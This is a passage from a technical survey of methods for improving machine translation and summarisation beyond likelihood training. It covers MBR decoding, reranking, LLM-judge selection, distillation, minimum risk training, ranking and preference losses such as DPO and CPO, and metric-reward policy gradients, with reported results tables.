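A is the most probable output, but MBR chooses B or C because they are much alike and together have 60% of the probability. MBR would choose A only if A's probability rose above 0.47, with B and C sharing the rest. In practice, MBR uses samples instead of the probabilities. Ten samples might contain A four times and B and C three times each, which gives the same averages.

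An empty output scores low under this rule because it resembles none of the other samples. With an exact-match metric, though, MBR returns the most frequent sample.

Eikema and Aziz's early results with METEOR and 30 samples were mixed. For Nepali and Sinhala, where the models had little training data, MBR scored 26.0 on average and beam search scored 24.3. For German, MBR did worse than beam search, scoring 34.4 compared with 37.1.

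Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, got much better results with a learned metric. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from a translation model with 375 million parameters and used several metrics in turn for MBR, including two versions of BLEURT, which predicts human ratings by comparing an output with a reference. Professional translators then marked errors under MQM. The scores below are average error penalties per segment for English to German, written as positive numbers, so lower is better:

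| Output | Log-probability | BLEU | MQM errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 4 beams | −11.5 | 34.3 | 2.03 |
| MBR with sentence BLEU | −11.2 | 34.7 | 1.86 |
| MBR with chrF | −13.2 | 34.2 | 2.14 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | −18.7 | 29.2 | 1.57 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | −24.4 | 25.4 | 1.66 |
| Human translation | −38.0 | 31.5 | 0.39 |

MBR with BLEURT reduced errors by about a fifth, and both versions of BLEURT gave significantly better results than beam search. BLEU fell by 5 to 9 points, so a developer relying on it would have rejected these translations. The model also assigned them far lower probability than the beam output, and it assigned the human translation even less. From German to English, the newer BLEURT reduced errors from 0.35 to 0.27, but beam search already made few errors there, and the difference wasn't significant.

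MBR can also make outputs worse. Freitag and colleagues repeated the test with a weaker model of 93 million parameters and had translators rate the outputs from 0 to 6. MBR raised the larger model's rating from 4.47 to 4.67 but lowered the smaller model's from 4.31 to 3.55. The smaller model's BLEURT score had risen slightly, so anyone relying on that metric alone would have missed the damage. The samples serve as both candidates and stand-in references, and poor candidates seem to do more harm than poor references. BLEURT scores were lower when the small model supplied only the candidates than when it supplied only the references.

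MBR should work better for translation than for open-ended questions, because good translations of a sentence usually resemble each other. Good answers to a request for advice may differ, and MBR could then select the most conventional one.

### Reranking with a quality model

A simpler approach, called reranking or best-of-*N*, scores each candidate on its own. The scorer sees the input *x* and a candidate *h*, needs no reference, and the highest score wins:

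$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h \in H} q(x, h)$$

Reranking with a reference-free metric takes *N* scores, compared with *N*² for MBR. But it lacks the protection MBR gets from penalising candidates that are unlike all the others. When Freitag and colleagues reranked their 1,000 samples with two early reference-free versions of COMET, the human ratings were 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search. Some of the chosen translations had nothing to do with the source.

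Two years later, Finkelstein, Naskar and colleagues (2023) found in *MBR and QE Finetuning* that reranking beat beam search. They used a reference-free version of MetricX to choose among 256 candidates, and the MQM error score for English to German fell from 1.42 to 1.29. They had a better scorer, and their sampling method excluded very improbable tokens, so fewer candidates were nonsense.

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) tested to what extent sampling more candidates can make up for using a smaller model. They drew up to 1,024 samples per input from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, without further fine-tuning, and used CometKiwi-22 to choose one. Four bilingual annotators then rated 50 English–Japanese segments from 0 to 100 under ESA, giving the human reference an average of 73.5.

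| Parameters | One sample | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 |

Reranking helped at every size, and the smaller models gained most. It brought the 14-billion-parameter model level with a single sample from the 72-billion one, but the 3-billion model stayed well behind the 32-billion one. These ratings support a weaker claim than Tan and colleagues make when they write that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger ones with a single sample. The baseline was also weak, since it was a single random sample at temperature 1. Beam search or greedy decoding would probably have reduced the advantage from reranking.

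Much of the gain comes from the first few candidates. For English-to-Chinese translation, the 7-billion-parameter model's XCOMET score rose from 73.6 with one sample to 77.0 with eight and 79.1 with 1,024. These figures may be inflated because XCOMET is related to the metric used to choose the outputs, a distortion covered in a later section. However, MetricX shows a similar pattern.

Reranking failed for translation from English into Icelandic, a language most of the Qwen models handled badly. As the number of candidates grew, BLEU and chrF fell for every model except the largest, while all the neural metrics rose. The chosen translations often mixed in words from other languages, such as Chinese, and neither the scorer nor the neural metrics used for evaluation penalised this properly. When models handle a language this badly, the language check from the previous section has to come before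 scoring.

### Having a language model compare the candidates

The scorer can also be a general-purpose language model that compares candidates in pairs. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way for 23 translation directions. A model translates the text and then revises its latest version seven times, which gives eight candidates. Gemini 3.5 Flash compares every pair twice, with the order swapped the second time. A candidate gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat, and the system selects the candidate with the highest total.

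They tested the selection step on human-rated translations from the previous year's competition. The data had about 200 paragraphs each for English to Chinese and English to Russian, and they randomly chose eight translations of each paragraph. Kendall's correlation, like Spearman's, compares two rankings. A random pick would find the best of the eight translations 12.5% of the time.

| Selection method | Kendall, Chinese | Best one picked, Chinese | Kendall, Russian | Best one picked, Russian |
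|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, in pairs | 0.22 | 20% | 0.31 | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini, in pairs | 0.17 | 22% | 0.22 | 30% |
| MetricX-24-XXL, one at a time | 0.02 | 18% | 0.06 | 18% |

The judges ranked the translations better than every metric tested. The best metric, a large CometKiwi, reached 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian. But for Chinese, the judges were only slightly better at finding the single best translation. The experiment also can't show whether comparing translations in pairs helped, because no language model scored them one at a time. The candidates came from different systems, whereas eight revisions by one model are probably more alike and harder to rank.

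The order matters more for some judges than for others. On the Chinese texts, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts on about half of the pairs when the order changed, while Gemini 3.5 Flash did so on 14%.

Selection can still help after extensive training. In *Marco Large Translation Model at WMT2025*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied MBR to 100 candidates from a 14-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT and reinforcement learning. They also added a score for how well the words of the source and translation matched, because models trained on neural metrics sometimes produce fluent translations that leave things out. The average XCOMET score over 13 language pairs rose from 78.0 to 79.3. The MBR step used COMET-22, so part of that rise may again come from the relationship between the two metrics.

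### The cost in samples and metric calls

All of these methods generate *N* outputs for each input, but they differ in how much scoring they need.

| Method | Scoring calls | 8 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking | *N* | 8 | 100 |
| MBR | *N*² | 64 | 10,000 |
| Judge comparing pairs in both orders | *N*(*N*−1) | 56 | 9,900 |

Comparing Freitag and colleagues' 1,000 samples with one another required a million BLEURT scores per sentence, and they found two ways to reduce this number. With only 8 random samples for English to German, or 13 for German to English, MBR still had a higher BLEURT score than beam search. They could also keep all 1,000 candidates and compare each with just five stand-in references, which takes 5,000 scores per sentence and preserved much of the gain. They used BLEURT both to choose the translations and to evaluate them, so these results show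 that the shortcuts approximate full MBR, but human ratings might show a smaller benefit.

UvA-MT chose among 16 candidates, eight from each of two models, in two stages. It first found a winner within each model's group, then compared each winner with the other group's candidates. This took 142 comparisons, instead of the 240 needed to compare all 16 with one another.

Tan and colleagues give a formula for the total computation of reranking. A model with $M$ parameters reads a prompt of *P* tokens once and writes *N* outputs of *T* tokens, and a scorer with $m$ parameters reads *S* tokens for each:

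$$C \approx 2M(P + NT) + 2mNS$$

For a prompt and an output of 100 tokens each, generating eight candidates with a 14-billion-parameter model and scoring them with a half-billion-parameter model takes about 27 trillion operations. Generating a single output with a 72-billion-parameter model takes 29 trillion. On English to Chinese, the smaller model with eight candidates did slightly better on the neural metrics, though not on BLEU, and its weights take up a fifth as much memory. With a short prompt and a long output, the larger model would need less computation. In most of their other comparisons, Tan and colleagues found that a larger model gave better quality for the same computation.

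### Distilling the chosen outputs

A developer who can't spend this much compute on every request can instead use MBR or reranking once to choose outputs, then fine-tune the model on them, which is a form of distillation. The fine-tuned model then runs with ordinary greedy or beam search. This requires retraining, but it uses the usual SFT loss and needs no new human references.

Finkelstein and colleagues tested this on English to German. Their first experiments used the source sentences of about 30,000 human translations, so they could compare the model's chosen outputs with the human references. Later experiments used 200,000 English sentences from the web. All rows except the second use beam search at the end.

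| Model | COMET-20 | MQM errors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8 | 1.42 |
| Original, with reranking | 59.2 | 1.29 |
| Fine-tuned on its own beam search outputs | 57.1 | – |
| Fine-tuned on its own MBR outputs | 58.0 | – |
| Fine-tuned on its own reranked outputs | 59.6 | – |
| Fine-tuned on human references | 61.0 | 1.18 |
| Human references, then its own reranked outputs | 61.1 | 1.10 |
| Human references, then a larger model's reranked outputs | 62.4 | 1.09 |

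After training on its own reranked outputs, the model did about as well with beam search as the original did with 256 candidates. Training on its own beam search outputs made it worse, so the benefit came from the reranking. Training on human references helped more, and adding reranked outputs to them helped a little further. The larger teacher, Google's PaLM 2, had a clear advantage on COMET but almost none in the human ratings.

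Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, found a case where distillation barely helped. They took about 2,000 English sentences per language, had GPT-4o-mini translate each one 16 times, and kept the translation that CometKiwi scored highest. Fine-tuning TowerBase-7B, a translation model without instruction tuning, on these translations brought it level with the official instruction-tuned version, which was trained on 637,000 examples. But a stronger Tower model that had already gone through SFT gained only 0.3 points on the metric used to choose the data and lost 0.2 and 0.3 on two others. GPT-4o-mini's own translations scored slightly below that model's on most languages, so even the best of 16 may have been little better than what the model already produced. The stronger model did improve when it was trained on all 16 candidates to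 make its log-probabilities correlate better with their quality scores.

Distillation is therefore worthwhile when the chosen outputs are clearly better than what the model already writes and the model will handle enough requests. Generating 256 candidates for each of 200,000 sentences produces 51 million outputs. Compared with reranking eight candidates per request, a distilled model generates seven fewer outputs each time, so it takes about 7 million requests to make up for the initial generation alone. For a smaller service, or one whose model changes often, reranking a few candidates per request takes less compute.

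## Training on scored outputs without reinforcement learning

Distillation keeps the best candidate for each input and discards the others, along with their scores. Those scores show which of the model's likely outputs are bad, and by how much. A developer can use them by changing the loss so that the model learns to give higher probabilities to outputs with better scores, while still training on batches of text much as SFT does.

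### Minimum risk training

Och's method from 2003 tuned a dozen weights to reduce translation errors. Minimum risk training has the same aim but adjusts every parameter of a neural model. For each input, the model proposes a set of candidates *S* and a metric scores them. Training then lowers the risk, which is minus the average score, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$R = -\sum_{y \in S} Q(y\mid x)\, s(y,y^*), \qquad Q(y\mid x) = \frac{p(y\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'\in S} p(y'\mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

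*Q* rescales the candidates' probabilities so that they sum to 1, and α sets how much the differences between them count. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three candidates and four possible models, with α set to 1.

| Candidate | Score | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
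| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Risk | | −0.50 | −0.61 | −0.71 | −0.83 |

The risk falls as probability moves to A. Training compares each score with the weighted average, which is 0.50 for Model 1. It raises A's log-probability with a strength of 0.2 × (1.0 − 0.5), or 0.10, and lowers B's with a strength of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3), also 0.10. C's score equals the average, so training doesn't push it up or down. Training uses only the metric's scores, so the metric can change in jumps, as BLEU does.

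The method uses the same sentence pairs as SFT, but sampling and scoring take extra computation. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 translations of each sentence and scored them with a smoothed sentence-level BLEU. On 20 GPUs, likelihood training reached its best BLEU after about 20 hours. Minimum risk training started from that model and took about 30 more hours to achieve most of its gain. The results depended heavily on α, which worked best at 0.005. At that setting, a translation a million times as probable as another gets only 7% more weight.

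BLEU rose by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese–English test sets, but by only 1.4 for English to French and 1.6 for English to German. Shen and colleagues suggest that Chinese gained more because it differs more from English and because its data had four references per sentence. They also had two people compare 100 Chinese–English translations without knowing which model wrote which. One preferred the new model's translation in 54% of cases and the old model's in 22%; for the other, the figures were 53% and 25%. Since the training had optimised BLEU directly, these judgements are better evidence of a real improvement than the BLEU scores.

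The same loss works with learned metrics. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used it to study these metrics by examining what a model learns to write when trained on one metric's scores.

### Smaller gains over stronger baselines

Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017), in *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, started from much better translation models and compared several losses that score whole outputs. They trained on 160,000 German–English sentence pairs and used beam search to generate 16 candidates per sentence. In the table, "best" means the candidate with the highest BLEU.

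| Loss | What training does | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | raises the probability of each reference token | 31.78 |
| Likelihood with label smoothing | the same, with a slightly softened target | 32.23 |
| Max-margin | makes the best candidate outscore the model's favourite | 32.55 |
| Multi-margin | makes the best candidate outscore every other one | 32.59 |
| Sequence likelihood | raises the best candidate's share of the probability | 32.68 |
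| Softmax-margin | the same, with extra pressure on bad candidates | 32.71 |
| Expected risk | minimum risk training | 32.84 |

The last five rows also include the label-smoothing loss. Label smoothing gives the reference token slightly less than all of the target probability and spreads the rest evenly over the vocabulary. It takes almost no extra computation and added 0.45 BLEU. Minimum risk training, which requires sampling and scoring outputs, added another 0.61. Scores varied by only about 0.1 between repeated runs, so this gain is real, but it is far below the 3 points that would usually show up in human ratings at WMT 2025. Minimum risk training added 2.75 points to an older kind of network that scored only 23.93, so some of the large early gains probably came from weak baselines.

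Edunov and colleagues also tested variations of the method, mostly with five candidates per sentence. Minimum risk training alone raised BLEU from 32.21 to 32.45, and combining it with the token-level loss raised it to 32.85. Generating all the candidates once, before training, made training 26 times faster but kept only about a third of the gain, because the model soon learned to distinguish them. Unlike Shen and colleagues, they left the reference out of the candidate set. The risk depends only on the candidates' relative probabilities, so when the reference is included, a model can lower the risk by making nearly every output improbable, as long as the reference stays slightly more probable than the other candidates. Training sometimes collapsed in this way.

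On English to French, with 35.5 million sentence pairs, the gain was 0.37 BLEU. For a stronger version of that model, continuing ordinary training briefly on news text added 0.24 BLEU, about the same as the 0.20 from minimum risk training on all the data. Minimum risk training on news text added 0.45.

Their results for summarising news articles into headlines show what training on a metric can and can't do:

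| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing only | 36.53 | 18.10 | 33.93 |
| Then risk with ROUGE-1 | 36.96 | 17.61 | 34.18 |
| Then risk with ROUGE-2 | 36.65 | 18.32 | 34.07 |
| Then risk with ROUGE-L | 36.70 | 17.88 | 34.29 |

Each model did best on the metric it was trained on, and training on ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L lowered ROUGE-2 scores. If the headlines had improved overall, all three scores should have risen.

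### Sampling near the reference

Most of the cost of minimum risk training comes from generating text during training. Reward-augmented maximum likelihood avoids this by making altered copies of the reference. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, replace the single reference with a distribution *q* that favours outputs with a high reward *r*, and then train with the usual loss on samples from it:

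$$q(y\mid y^*) \propto e^{\,r(y,y^*)/\tau}, \qquad L = -\sum_y q(y\mid y^*)\,\log p(y\mid x)$$

In the translation experiments, the reward was the negative of the number of words that differed from the reference. At a temperature τ of 0.85, a particular sentence with one changed word is 31% as likely to be drawn as the reference, and one with two changed words is 10% as likely. But there are so many altered sentences that training rarely uses the exact reference. At τ = 0, the method becomes ordinary likelihood training.

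The method needs only the SFT data, and a separate process can prepare the samples while the model trains. The model can start from random weights. Training also gives it practice continuing from imperfect text, although the errors are random rather than its own.

On English to French, average BLEU rose from 36.50 to 36.91 with the best of five temperatures on the test set. The other four gained between 0.07 and 0.30. In speech recognition, the share of wrongly identified speech sounds fell from 22.2% to 19.9%. The weakness for text is that a reward based on the number of changed words is the same for "the cat lay on the mat" and "the cat galaxy on the mat". Norouzi and colleagues suggest sampling by BLEU instead but didn't try it, and BLEU also gives those two sentences the same score.

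Koyamada and colleagues found that forward-KL training, a version of this method, did slightly worse than ordinary likelihood training, so the gain of 0.4 BLEU may not carry over to other set-ups.

### Ranking losses

An SFT model often assigns a higher probability to its worse outputs than to its better ones. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2022) compared the summaries with the highest and lowest ROUGE scores among several that the model BART generated for the same news article. BART gave the higher-scoring summary a higher probability only 54.8% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

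BRIO trains the model to rank its candidates in the same order as the metric. It generates several summaries of each article, sorts them by ROUGE from best to worst, and adds up a penalty for every pair in which the better one isn't far enough ahead:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(y_j) - f(y_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

Here *f* is the log-probability of a summary, adjusted for its length, and λ is the amount by which each summary's *f* should exceed that of the summary ranked just below it. If λ is 0.05 and two neighbouring summaries have *f* values of −1.0 for the better and −0.9 for the worse, the penalty is 0.15. Once the better summary's *f* is higher by at least 0.05, the penalty is zero and the pair no longer affects training. Minimum risk training has no such threshold and keeps moving probability towards the best candidate.

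The ranking loss alone ruins the model as a writer, so BRIO adds it to the SFT loss with a weight. Small weights helped a little, the best was 100, and the scores fell again at 1,000. The table gives ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 for three collections of news articles:

| Dataset | SFT | BRIO |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 44.29 / 21.17 | 47.78 / 23.55 |
| XSum | 47.46 / 24.69 | 49.07 / 25.59 |
| New York Times | 55.78 / 36.61 | 57.75 / 38.64 |

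After BRIO training, the model gave the better summary a higher probability 79.6% of the time. These gains are several times larger than those from minimum risk training on headlines, but ROUGE both ranked the training summaries and measured the result. In the comparison with GPT-3 described earlier, people preferred the summaries with much lower ROUGE scores, so a three-point gain doesn't show that readers would notice an improvement.

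Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, partly addressed this problem with a method called SLiC. It scores each candidate by how closely the model's internal representation of it matches that of the reference, so training never uses ROUGE. The loss takes one better and one worse candidate at a time:

$$L = \max\big(0,\; \beta - \log p(y^+\mid x) + \log p(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

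A second term keeps the model close to its fine-tuned starting point. SLiC generates its candidates in one round of decoding before training, so it needs less compute than any method that keeps generating text. Zhao and colleagues compared versions of SLiC on four summarisation datasets, using a 500-million-parameter model. The gains below are relative improvements in ROUGE over SFT, and only figures within the same group are comparable.

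| Group | Version | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | ROUGE | 3.26% |
| | the model's own representations | 3.20% |
| Loss | one pair at a time | 4.27% |
| | BRIO's loss over the whole list | 3.49% |
| | expected score, as in minimum risk training | 3.47% |
| Starting checkpoint chosen by | ROUGE | 3.96% |
| | perplexity | 4.93% |

Training on another measure improved ROUGE almost as much as training on ROUGE did. The gain is therefore less likely to come only from quirks of ROUGE, although both measures still score closeness to the same reference. Choosing the starting checkpoint by perplexity also worked better than choosing it by ROUGE, mainly because of one dataset. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that held-out loss is a better guide when another stage of training follows.

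Zhao and colleagues also report that SLiC models no longer needed a carefully chosen beam size or rules against repetition. This is consistent with the models now assigning higher probability to better outputs.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

SLiC's pairwise loss has an arbitrary margin, β. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains on a chosen and a rejected output for each input, but its loss comes from an argument about rewards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out this argument in a few steps.

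Suppose every output has a reward *r*, and the goal is a model with a high expected reward that stays close to the starting model $p_0$. If a KL penalty with weight β measures the distance, the best possible model is

$$p^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities sum to 1. This resembles the target in reward-augmented likelihood, except that it also favours outputs that the starting model already finds probable. Solving for the reward gives

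$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

A standard model of choices, known as Bradley–Terry, says that the probability of someone preferring $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where σ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. *Z* is practically impossible to compute, but it is the same for both outputs and cancels in the subtraction. Putting the model being trained in place of $p^*$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss:

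$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

At the start, *p* equals $p_0$ and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen output by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. The bracket is then 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. The loss is also 0.47 if the chosen output's log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one's falls by 6. DPO can therefore make the chosen output less probable, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls by more.

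Training generates no text and needs only the pairs and the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method for pairs that people had labelled (covered in the section on human preferences). A metric can also label pairs, with the highest-scoring candidate as the chosen output and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

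Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, compared this approach with SFT. They didn't test plain DPO but a variant called contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which drops the starting model and adds an SFT term on the chosen output:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p(y^-\mid x)}\right) - \log p(y^+\mid x)$$

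The SFT term works against the problem of the chosen output becoming less probable. They trained ALMA-13B, a translation model, on about 20,000 source texts in ten language directions. Each text had three candidate translations, from ALMA itself, GPT-4 and a human translator, and a reference-free version of xCOMET labelled them. The SFT model trained on just the chosen translations. These are the results for translation out of English:

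| Training | xCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO, all three candidates | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO, without the human translations | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO, without GPT-4 | 92.22 | 83.16 | 46.82 |
| CPO, human translation always chosen | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 |
| CPO, ALMA's own samples only | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 |

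With all three candidates, CPO scored higher than SFT on both neural metrics but lowered chrF, while SFT improved all three scores. For translation into English, CPO also improved all three. There were no human ratings, so it isn't clear whether readers would prefer the CPO or SFT translations.

In the sixth row's dataset, every chosen translation had a higher xCOMET score than the rejected one, yet training on the pairs lowered xCOMET by 5 points. SFT on the same human translations caused no such drop. This is probably because the loss rewards *any* difference between chosen and rejected outputs. If people wrote all the chosen translations and machines wrote all the rejected ones, a model can lower its loss by learning what distinguishes human writing, whether or not that improves the translation. Labelling the pairs with chrF caused the same problem, because the human translation was also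 the reference and so was always chosen. Training on those pairs with CPO lowered chrF from 49.5 to 42.5.

Using only ALMA's own outputs mostly avoids this problem, since both translations in a pair come from the same model. However, ALMA has to generate many samples, 50 per text in this case. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues got the best results when the chosen output scored about 5% above ALMA's usual translation and the rejected one about 10% below it. Rejected outputs that scored much lower helped less.

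### Changing the SFT loss itself

Other methods still use only the references as supervision but don't require the output to match them exactly. *Don't Take It Literally* (Liu et al.) proposes a loss that, like BLEU, looks for pieces of the reference anywhere in the output. For each run of *n* reference words, the loss computes the probability the model assigns to that run at every position, and gives the most weight to the positions where that probability is highest. When *n* is small, the loss tolerates reordering and errors. When *n* is the length of the whole reference, it becomes the ordinary SFT loss.

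This takes little more computation than SFT and helps most where word order is the main difficulty. One translation model that predicts all its words at once improved from 17.1 to 23.1 BLEU on English to German, compared with 27.5 for a standard Transformer. The advantage shrank when such models could revise their output several times. Training with the loss also worked much better than SFT when references contained shuffled, repeated or missing words. These results don't show that the loss would help an ordinary language model trained on clean references.

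Energy-based fine-tuning, from March 2026, compares the model's text with the reference by meaning instead of by words. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, pass both through a frozen copy of the original model and record its internal activations, written φ. Training then tries to make the average activations match, where *q* is the distribution of references:

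$$L = \Big\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p}\big[\phi(x,\hat y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\phi(x,y)\big] \Big\|^2$$

The method is mechanically reinforcement learning, since the model generates text and the update is a policy gradient, but its supervision comes from reference texts, with no need for a metric, answer checker or preference data. The reward is higher when a sample resembles the reference and lower when it resembles the other samples. The penalty for resembling other samples discourages the model from writing the same thing every time. The RLSR experiment in the first section rewarded similarity alone, so its reward had no such effect. The samples are only eight tokens long, which limits the computation needed, and the SFT loss remains as a second term.

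*Energy-Based Fine-Tuning* (2026), by the same researchers, reports results for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In programming, the method beat SFT and matched reinforcement learning that used unit tests as its reward. In translation, it had the best COMET scores of the three methods on both news-style and informal text. It also reached a lower held-out loss than SFT, whereas reinforcement learning made that loss much worse. If this holds up, training on whole outputs doesn't have to worsen likelihood. However, the programming scores measure only whether code works, so COMET is the only evidence on text quality, and it mostly measures closeness to the reference.

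SFT can also change without any generated text. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* shows that many recent variants differ only in the target they set at each position:

$$\text{target} = w \cdot (\text{reference token}) + (1-w)\cdot(\text{some other distribution})$$

Ordinary SFT has *w* = 1, and label smoothing has *w* slightly below 1. A popular recent variant sets *w* to the model's own probability for the reference token and divides the rest according to the model's current predictions. In the cat example, "sat" has a probability of 0.3 and "lay" has 0.32. The target for "sat" is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51, so the upward push on "sat" is 0.21 instead of 0.7. The downward push on "lay" shrinks from 0.32 to about 0.10. This protects good alternatives, but the model also learns slowly from words it didn't expect, including those it most needs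 to learn.

The paper's own method, Target-SFT, distributes the remaining probability according to a blend of the model's predictions and a stronger teacher's. If the blend gave "lay" a probability of 0.5, the word's target would be 0.35 and training would push its probability up slightly. The method needs the teacher's probabilities for every training token, which a developer can compute once and store.

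All the evidence for Target-SFT is about reasoning accuracy, not text quality. On mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 16.7% after SFT, 32.9% with the probability-weighted variant and 38.1% with Target-SFT. On medical questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 47.4% with plain SFT but only 38.6% with the weighted variant, and Target-SFT was barely ahead of plain SFT at 47.7%. Softening the target seems to help when the model already knows the subject and the references show only one way of writing the answer. For translation and summarisation, the nearest evidence is the 0.45 BLEU that Edunov and colleagues gained from label smoothing.

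*RASFT* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brings scored outputs back into this kind of SFT. The model attempts each problem several times, and an automatic checker marks the answers. The more often the model succeeds, the less weight training gives to the reference solution. The model's correct solutions join the training data, and its wrong ones count only towards the success rate. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 27.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 13.5% for SFT and 25.0% for the best other variant. With 7 billion parameters, the lead over the best other variant shrank to 0.3 points. These results again measure accuracy, and the method needs answers that can be marked right or wrong, which is rarely possible for a translation or a summary.

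## Reinforcement learning with the task metric as reward

Minimum risk training only moves probability between the candidates it has sampled for an input, while reinforcement learning (RL) works on the model's whole distribution. In RL, the model generates new outputs throughout training, and the task metric scores each one. That score is the reward, which determines how much training raises or lowers the output's probability. RL is the most direct way to address the mismatch between likelihood and evaluation, but whether it beats longer SFT on the same references is less clear than the early results suggested.

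### The policy gradient

As in Och's day, BLEU itself has no slope for training to follow, but the *expected* BLEU of a model's samples does. A small change in the weights slightly changes the probability of every output, and the average score moves slightly with it. With θ for the weights, the expected score on an input *x* is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\, s(y)$$

Only the probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. So

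$$\nabla J = \sum_y s(y)\,\nabla p_\theta(y\mid x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y\mid x)\, s(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[s(y)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The last expression is the policy gradient. It multiplies by the score but never differentiates it. To estimate the gradient, the training software samples an output from the model, scores it with the metric, and computes ∇log *p* for it, as SFT does for a reference. Each update is an SFT step on the model's own output, weighted by that output's score. If the model writes "the cat lay on the mat", which has a BLEU+1 of 0.49, the update gets about half the weight it would get for a perfect match.

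BLEU is never negative, so this rule pushes up every output the model happens to sample, including the bad ones. On average it still works, because outputs compete for the same probability and better ones get a stronger push. But single updates are very noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline *b* from the score:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[(s(y)-b)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

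Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) show in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* that subtracting a baseline *b* from the reward leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as *b* doesn't depend on the sampled output. The extra term is *b* times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

Suppose a model can write only two outputs, each with probability 0.5, and they score 0.9 and 0.8. Increasing the model's single weight raises the first output's log-probability at a rate of 0.5 and lowers the second's at the same rate. Without a baseline, sampling the first output gives an update of 0.45 and sampling the second gives −0.40. The average update is 0.025 in favour of the better output, but the individual updates are so much larger that it takes many samples to estimate this average. Subtracting a baseline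 of 0.85 from each score makes the update 0.025 for either sample.

Much of the work on RL for text has gone into choosing the baseline *b*. It can be a running average of past scores, a score predicted by a small model trained for the purpose, or the score of the model's own greedy output. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (2020) changed the greedy-output baseline and reduced the noise further.

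### The starting point and the KL penalty

As the first section explained, an untrained model gives RL almost nothing to reinforce. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. An untrained model with a 10,000-word vocabulary has a perplexity of about 10,000, while one of the paper's models had a perplexity of 50 after likelihood training. Ranzato and colleagues could never get RL from a random start to converge in a reasonable time. Today's pretrained models can produce some good outputs before any SFT, so a few recent experiments skip that stage.

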